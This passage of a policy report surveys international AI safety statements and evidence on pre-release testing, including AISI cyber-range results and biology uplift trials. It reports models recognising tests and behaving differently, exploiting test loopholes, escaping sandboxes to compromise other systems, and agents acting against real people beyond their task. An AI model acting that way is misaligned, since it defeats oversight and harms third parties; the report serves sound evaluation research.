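The scientists wanted governments to require rigorous safety evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring both before and after deployment, according to the FAR.AI overview. They asked for this even though a good test result is less reassuring if a model can deceive its makers. Combining these checks makes sense if they fail in different ways. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave well during it and badly in ordinary use, where monitoring could catch the bad behaviour.

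The signatories also proposed protections that do not depend on detecting a model's misbehavior. They called for research into systems that are safe by design, rather than systems to which a company adds safety at the end. They also proposed global red lines for what AI systems do, with an international body to coordinate standards and ways of verifying compliance. Besides Bengio and Yao, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

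That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. A companion report evaluated 18 leading models for signs of having crossed them. Concordia AI is not neutral, since its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, but the project shows that Chinese researchers were running such tests as well as calling for them.

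### London, 2026: a legal duty to test

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was mostly about attackers. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed again. The full text of the declaration is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from the institute that Zhang founded.

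The signatories expected that within a year, groups and individuals with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely. In Beijing two years earlier, they had written that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. They now wrote that some systems could perform attacks that once took specialists weeks, and discussed who should have access to them.

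For cyberattacks, they wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds together. A model that crossed one would have to be tested before deployment, and its release would be delayed. They wanted a "legal compact" to make this binding and did not consider voluntary promises enough. Developers could use the delay, which need not be permanent, to assess the risks and give trusted defenders early access, so that defenders could fix vulnerable software before attackers got the model. The scientists considered delays especially important for open-weight models, because a developer cannot undo their release.

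This plan has a practical gap, because somebody must know roughly how capable a model is before they can tell whether it has reached the threshold for testing. A developer could run quick tests during training, or assume that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor. The statement does not specify a method, and a developer that did little preliminary testing might never trigger the full tests.

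The plan for biological weapons was similar but less definite. Unlike the plan for cyberattacks, it did not say that a bad result should delay a release. Leading AI countries would learn to measure whether models give both experts and beginners meaningful help with such weapons. The relevant authorities would get early access to the most worrying systems, under a tiered scheme modelled on the safety levels for biology laboratories, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". The scientists also wanted developers to study how to keep the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models, because no filter can protect a model whose weights are public.

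The IDAIS statement with the strongest demand for testing before release applies that demand to only one kind of danger. It mentions loss of control only at the end, as one of the broader risks for which current cybersecurity problems should serve as a warning.

In October 2026, a larger group went further. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, used an open letter to call for developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also asked for containment standards, an international body to oversee them and a register of serious incidents. The letter followed several incidents in which models broke out of poorly isolated environments and compromised other organisations' systems. It is relevant to testing because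 a test of a model's hacking ability can cause harm if the model escapes its sandbox.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents are mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential danger. Even if he is right, such failures are a good reason to have engineering standards. His objection applies more to the wider fears behind the letter than to the containment of tests.

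CNA also reports that the Trump administration had just lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Even a capable government tester may need another government's consent to examine a foreign model.

### The Singapore Consensus

The IDAIS scientists made demands of governments and companies. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities, so a scientist could support all of it and still oppose a legal duty to test.

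The 2025 edition, which followed a conference in Singapore that April, divided safety research into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after deployment. The aim was defence in depth, so that better design might remove a danger that testers miss, and monitoring might reveal one that survives both.

In the July 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann kept these three areas and added a fourth, societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand the harm if a dangerous system gets through anyway. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder to build a pathogen whichever model supplied the design. The addition fits with another judgement in the 2026 edition, that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, so it is sensible to prepare for the possibility that a clean result is wrong.

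Besides question sets and sandboxes, the risk assessment chapter in the 2026 edition has separate sections on the safety of whole systems, their effects once people use them, loss of control, and secure infrastructure for evaluations. Casper and Mindermann also sort the research priorities by policy area, which makes the agenda easier for officials to use. Governments still have to decide whether to require a test and what to do about the result.

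### The International AI Safety Reports

The participants at Bletchley also started a regular review of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as its chair. The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies, so citing it as an endorsement of testing before release would be a mistake. It is more useful as evidence of whether such tests work.

In the first full edition, in January 2025, the experts described most existing evaluations as "spot checks" of how a system behaves in particular situations. These can reveal hazards before a company deploys a model. But they often miss hazards, and can make a model look more or less capable than it is, because test conditions differ from the real world. In October, in one of two shorter updates published that year, the experts drew attention to early evidence that some models could recognise when they were being tested.

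The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February with the backing of more than 30 countries, found that reliable testing before deployment had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use or exploited loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. The report also found that a model's test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

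The 2026 report also contains evidence in favour of testing. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An inconclusive test can be useful if the developer responds to the uncertainty with caution.

### A survey of experts in 2023

Support for these tests among specialists is older than any of the statements. In the spring of 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and received 51 replies. They published the results as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

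The researchers asked participants how much they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 51 people who replied, 98% (all but about one) somewhat or strongly agreed with each of several practices, including risk assessments before deployment, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party model audits, and red-teaming.

This agreement is striking, but the sample was small and the researchers chose whom to invite. Forty-one of the people they approached did not answer. Participants on average agreed with all 50 statements, which suggests that the group favoured safety measures in general. It is also easier to agree that companies should test their models than to agree on what should happen when a model fails, and many of the later documents have the same weakness.

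### How the documents compare

Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Five more had joined by the time the commitments were updated in July 2025, Concordia AI reports. The companies promise to have specialist teams red-team their models before releasing or updating them, according to the text published by Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site. For large models, they give priority to general reasoning and to safety and reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In the 2025 version, they also promise to assess abuse in high-risk situations more thoroughly, but the text doesn't define the risks. A company could keep its promise to test before release without checking whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

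The table lists these texts alongside those from governments and companies. It leaves out the survey and the October 2026 letter, which was mainly about containment.

| Date | Document | Kind | Testing before release or deployment | Who tests | Main threats | Tests before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | IDAIS, Oxford | Scientists' statement | Yes, as proof to regulators | Developers; independent auditors | Misuse; loss of control; weakened institutions | Not named, but covers training |
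| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Government declaration | No time given | Developers | Misuse; problems of control | Not named |
| Nov 2023 | Chair's statement on safety testing | Summary of a meeting of governments and companies | Yes | Developers; outsiders, with government support | National security; public safety; harm to society | Unclear |
| Mar 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Scientists' statement | Implied | Developers | Weapons; cyberattack; self-copying; power-seeking; deception | Not named, but covers development |
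| May 2024 | Seoul company commitments | Voluntary promises | Yes | Developers; outsiders "as appropriate" | Severe risks, which each company defines | Unclear; covers training "as appropriate" |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Government statement | No time given | Outside evaluators | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of oversight | Not named |
| Sept 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Scientists' statement | Yes | Developers; independent auditors | Misuse; loss of control | Not named, but approval could precede further training |
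| Jan 2025 | International AI Safety Report 2025 | Review of evidence | Discusses it; makes no demand | – | Misuse; malfunctions, including loss of control; wider social risks | No demand |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | Government statement | No | – | None linked to testing | No |
| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Research agenda | Studies it; makes no demand | – | Misuse; loss of control | No demand |
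| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Scientists' statement | Yes | Developers | Deception; loss of control | Not named |
| July 2025 | Chinese company commitments | Voluntary promises | Yes | Companies' own specialist teams | Unreliability; abuse in high-risk settings | Not named |
| Feb 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Review of evidence | Discusses it; makes no demand | – | Misuse; malfunctions, including loss of control; wider social risks | No demand, but counts internal use as deployment |
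| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Government declaration | No | – | None linked to testing | No |
| Apr 2026 | IDAIS, London | Scientists' statement | Yes, above a cyber threshold | Developers; national evaluators | Cyberattack; biological weapons | Not named |
| July 2026 | Shanghai chair's statement | Conference statement | No | – | Misuse; loss of control; systemic risks | No |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | Research agenda | Studies it; makes no demand | – | Misuse; loss of control, including gradual disempowerment | No demand |

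Thirteen of these texts contain demands or promises, and seven of those clearly call for testing or proof of safety before release or deployment. Support for this is close to universal in the texts from scientists and companies, but not in those from governments. Both sets of company promises include it, as do four of the five IDAIS statements, and the fifth implies it. Of the six texts from governments and intergovernmental conferences, only the chair's statement from Bletchley includes it, and that statement covers ten countries and the European Union.

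The texts also agree less on more specific questions. Most of the seven concern attackers or models that act on their own, and none includes a test for gradual disempowerment. None clearly requires a test before a company's own staff start using a model, although the Oxford and Venice statements and the Seoul commitments also cover the training stage.

There are also fewer separate judgements than documents, because many of the same people signed or worked on several of them. Bengio and Yao signed all five IDAIS statements, and Russell and Zhang signed at least four. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Russell, Yao and Zhang have advised on it. Bengio, Russell, Xue and Zhang also helped write the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’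 on AI* points out that many of the more than 200 prominent people who called for international red lines in September 2025 had already signed an earlier statement on red lines.

When the same scientists sign repeatedly, it shows that they still hold their view, but it doesn't show that more scientists have come to share it. People who think the dangers are exaggerated are also less likely to attend a meeting on AI safety or sign its statement. The agreement is still informative because it has lasted for three years among senior researchers in two rival countries whose governments have not made the same commitment to each other. But the five IDAIS statements are best counted as the developing position of one group. The governments and companies that met at Bletchley and Seoul are a second group, and the Chinese companies with their own commitments are a third. These groups overlap, since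 Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines.

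## The case for testing as a shared minimum, and what misuse tests have measured

Governments, companies and scientists agree more widely on testing than on which dangers matter most or what should follow from a bad result. People who defend testing before release as a shared minimum think it suits this situation because people who fear terrorists, people who fear runaway AI and people who think both fears are overblown all have a reason to find out what a new model can do.

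### Why people with different fears can agree on testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* will give governments, companies and the public a common understanding of what AI can do. The report brings together results from more than 30 systems that the institute has studied since November 2023. The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work independently, evasion of human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society.

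Some of these abilities are relevant to more than one fear. Being able to break into a company's network by itself would make a model useful to a criminal, and would also help a model trying to escape its developer's control. A single test of network attacks is therefore informative for people who worry about either. It is also informative for sceptics, because repeated failures by the best models would support their case.

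Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also supports common testing. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the company works with AISI and the US institute, CAISI, to assess its models' risks, and it wants developers to publish evaluations of how dangerous their models could be. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want this, since a company that tests carefully loses time to rivals that don't, but other careful companies have the same reason to accept a shared minimum.

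Defenders of testing also point out that it costs little compared with training a leading model, which takes many millions of dollars. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500.

People's time is the larger expense. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it. Trials with human volunteers take even more effort. Participants in the largest public laboratory trial so far spent a total of more than 22,000 hours at the bench. Testing takes few resources once a good automated test exists, which is an argument for sharing tests between countries, but building a new test can take far more, and the test may not stay useful for long.

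Tests can also do harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. A government that wants a shared minimum therefore has to pay for secure environments to run the tests in.

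Finally, testing before release gives a developer time to respond to a dangerous ability by strengthening its filters, restricting access or delaying the release. AISI doesn't claim that safeguards will stop all misuse, and its experts have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested. But they needed only 10 minutes to get biological information out of one leading system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

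Safeguards like these can delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls the time before then an "adaptation buffer", which software companies can use to fix weaknesses and governments can use to prepare for attacks. Both can do this much better if they know from testing what to expect. On this view, even a delay of a few months is worth having, and a test doesn't have to catch every danger to be worthwhile.

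### The special case of open weights

The argument for testing is stronger for open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall them or restore safeguards that users remove. AISI acknowledges that these models also have benefits, since users can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and study their internals.

If a company releases a closed model a month before testing it properly, it risks a month of misuse. With an open-weight model, the risk continues indefinitely because the company can't withdraw the weights. Testing can therefore affect who gets an open-weight model only if it happens before release. After release, people can only strengthen their defences against misuse of the model.

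A bad result also leaves an open-weight developer with fewer choices, since filters won't help. The developer could keep the weights private, publish a weaker model, or train a new one without the most dangerous material. AISI has seen early evidence that leaving harmful data out of training can keep a model from learning harmful skills, though it is unclear how well this works in practice. Retraining is expensive, so these developers have good reason to test early.

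A developer can reasonably argue that releasing an open-weight model makes no difference if attackers already have several that are at least as good. That argument doesn't cover a model that would give attackers something new, and the developer can find out which kind it has only by testing.

In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested for hacking, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Until open models catch up, only closed models have the newest abilities, and their developers can at least try to control who uses them. The safeguards on the open models barely slowed AISI's testers. One of these models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task but usually complied when asked again. Long attempts with it cost about $1.19 each.

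Because of this gap, tests of closed models also give some warning about open ones. After two closed models solved its hardest network in December 2026, AISI said that open-weight models might gain comparable abilities in 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (Fakti.bg).

Governments have tested at least one model shortly before its weights were due to become public. On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had announced it would release the weights at the end of the month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. The assessment gave defenders some information about the model before everyone could download it,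 but neither institute had the authority to stop the Chinese developer from publishing the weights.

### What models know about biology

The simplest evidence on biological misuse comes from question sets such as the VCT, the test about problems in virology laboratories. In 2025 the VCT's makers found that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities (reported in Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

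The study by Zhang, Knight and their colleagues, mentioned earlier, tested whether beginners could use this knowledge by comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. It had 57 participants. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 could program and did longer computer-based tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

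The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the results, was 2.63 to 6.87, so there is clearly some benefit, but its size is uncertain. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four question sets that experts had tried. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

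The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. This could mean that tests of a model alone exaggerate how much it would help a novice, or that novices will benefit more once they learn to use it well.

AISI ran a similar comparison, in which people with no scientific background wrote instructions for a virology experiment. It estimated that access to AI multiplied the odds of writing feasible instructions by 4.7, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20 of every 100 people with only the internet had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 20 to 80. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 would mean about 54 successes in every 100 people, or 2.7 times as many.

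The results of Anthropic's own trials changed as its models improved. In 2024 it gave some volunteers an early Claude model and others only the internet, assigned both groups basic laboratory procedures, and found no evidence that the model helped. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to draw up a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet, Último Segundo reports. These results call for some caution because, as Zhang, Knight and their colleagues note, earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

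### A trial in a real laboratory

Making a weapon takes more than a good plan, but most of these studies took place at a computer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

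The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it existed. The tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

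The number needed in each group, *n*, can be estimated with a standard formula:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. z₁ depends on how often the researchers are willing to report an effect that isn't there, and z₂ depends on the power they want. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which detects only an improvement, so z₁ is 1.645 at the usual 5% error rate. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. The first part of the formula comes to 6.18 and the rest to about 40.5, which gives about 250 people per group. A two-sided test, which could also detect whether AI made people worse, raises z₁ to 1.96 and the number of people per group to about 317. The actual groups were less than a third of the size needed for even the one-sided test.

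Hong and colleagues did a similar calculation after the trial and found that, if AI had truly doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial still provides some evidence against very large effects. If the models had made beginners ten times as likely to succeed, it would very probably have shown this. On the main measure, the results were compatible with the AI group succeeding at anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

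The AI group also showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But they could work only during four-hour sessions and couldn't ask a person for help, which made it harder. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

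### Why the novices failed

A later reanalysis suggests that bad advice from the models was part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the core tasks. Part of this task was planning that a participant could do at a computer. Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials for it, and the original analysis counted 56 of those 60 as having chosen correctly.

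Many of those 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task. If only the 29 with a workable plan could have succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on work was 12 out of 29, or about 41%, compared with 12 out of 56, or 21%, under the original count.

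The 41% may overstate what others would achieve with a good plan, because people who plan well may also be better in the laboratory. Even so, it matters whether the novices lacked manual skill or received poor advice, because developers can improve the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The researchers work for SecureBio and RAND, and SecureBio also took part in the question study that found a fourfold benefit.

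A trial with current models would be the best way to settle this. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still discussed such trials as future work. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier users did no better at cell culture. AISI's finding is also hard to interpret without the full results, because the most determined participants may have used the model more and worked harder.

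### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers often say they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. They mean that their evidence is too limited to show whether it has. The laboratory trial shows how this can happen. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. The trial found no significant benefit, but a doubling was well within the range compatible with its results, so the company couldn't have ruled it out. It could have ruled out a fivefold increase, at least for those models, tasks and participants.

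Anthropic used this reasoning for Claude Opus 4. After the planning trial, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific or technical education try to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore turned on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without waiting for proof that the model could help someone build such a weapon. These protections include automatic systems that check requests and answers and can block dangerous ones.

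This policy is cautious, but the phrase can hide poor testing. A developer may be unable to rule out a danger because its model is very capable or because its trial had only ten participants. Readers can tell which reason applies only if the developer also publishes the size of its tests and the range of effects consistent with the results.

In June 2026, Anthropic was more definite about Claude Mythos 5. It concluded in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because a model could save a skilled team months of work on a familiar kind of weapon without enabling the team to create a new kind.

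Somebody who stole the weights would not have to get past the model's safeguards, as ordinary users would. Anthropic itself judged that the model stayed below the higher threshold, and it wanted to sell the model, which is a good reason for an outside tester to examine the evidence as well. Developers make the same kind of judgement about hacking, and OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level for that risk, Critical.

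### Simulated cyberattacks

In cyber tests, a model can attempt the whole attack by itself. Testers build a cyber range, a practice network for the model to attack. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside.

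AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on this range in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed to solve. AISI concluded that updates to an existing model can raise its abilities considerably, so a test of one version may not be valid for the next.

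By December, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
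| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to compare models precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would have about a one in four chance of finishing three or fewer runs out of ten, and about the same chance of finishing six or more. The scores of three and six therefore don't prove that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this range, although it also solved another range that the earlier version couldn't. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because GPT-6.2 Astra would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs if its true success rate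 were below 78%.

Zero Energy was also a more realistic target. The Last Ones had no defensive software, and AISI had built a route through it for the model to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planned route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models, given only a goal, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

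The results have several limits. AISI turned off the models' safeguards. Nobody monitored the network for intruders or responded to alerts, and one of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach, although they still had no login credentials, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network.

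These limits mostly made the attack easier, but AISI thinks the models could have done better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide. The institute calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' skill at the tasks in the range, but it doesn't show how they would fare against a team of defenders.

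AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This is a serious gap in the evidence about skilled attackers. It matters less for unskilled attackers, because a model that can plan and carry out an attack by itself needs very little from the person who gives it the goal.

### How quickly cyber ability is growing

AISI measures the speed of progress with a different set of tests, made up of separate hacking problems. It estimates how long each problem would take a human expert, then calculates the problem length at which it expects a model to succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

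In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of problems models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but AISI said it was too early to tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

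Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate of the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the research organisation METR's tests of software work. The estimates of human time are less reliable because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the problems and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

The problems are also becoming too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them. The harder ranges are now more informative for the strongest models.

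### Do test scores predict real attacks?

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the net effect of current chatbots on biosecurity risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. He is more concerned about future models designed specifically for biological research. If he is right, a shared minimum for testing that covers only general-purpose chatbots would leave out the more dangerous systems.

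Many critics object more broadly that answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. An attacker also has to obtain materials, keep the work secret and persist through failures. The laboratory trial supports this objection. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology question sets, but those models didn't measurably raise the number of novices who finished. The novices may not have known enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

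Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics group very different skills together as tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. They estimate that someone can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks without supervision, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

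The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies heavily on hands-on skill. But fewer than 7% of that group completed all three core tasks. Jia and colleagues also cite the thousands of students who enter an international biology competition each year, but that is better evidence of what people can learn with support than of what a lone attacker could do.

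For biology, question sets are a reasonable first check even if they predict attacks poorly. A model that fails most of the questions after its testers have tried hard to help it do well is unlikely to be a good guide for a novice. A high score is a reason for the developer to pay for a proper trial, but it can't show that the model would help a novice, so question sets are a poor basis for a final decision.

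Tests resemble real attacks more closely in cybersecurity, since a model sends the same kinds of commands to a practice network as to a real one. The main difference is the defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the Zero Energy result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said it did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Help Net Security.

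The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases don't show whether tests before release would have predicted the attacks. To find out, researchers would need to compare models' test scores with what the same models later do against real networks. In April, AISI said it would start tracking how well AI-assisted hacking works on real systems, including in authorised security tests.

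## The objection that tests cannot rule danger out

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the simulated network that two newer OpenAI models solved every time. The newer models' successes prove that they can carry out such an attack, at least under those conditions. The older model's failures are harder to interpret, because it may lack the skill or may have needed more attempts, more time or better tools. Developers often rely on failures like these when they decide that a model is safe to release, but some researchers think this evidence is too weak to support that decision.

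Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety organisation, make this argument in detail in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They say that a test can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. A model that exploits a flaw in a program can do at least that much, but if it fails, somebody may still find a way to make it succeed. They also argue that many safety cases depend on two doubtful assumptions: that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests can't use it to cause harm, and that testers will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives.

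### What a clean result proves

Luck is part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed none of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's easier simulated network. Let *p* be the model's true success rate, meaning the share of attempts it would complete if it made many thousands. The chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

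(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

At 95% confidence, Opus 4.6's true success rate could have been as high as 26%, so ten runs are too few to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that succeeds about a quarter of the time.

The same formula gives the limit for any number of clean runs. When there are many runs, the limit is close to three divided by the number of runs.

| Runs with no success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
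|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy was $168, so 299 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. A developer can afford that, but a 1% success rate may still be dangerous, because an attacker who could make 300 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

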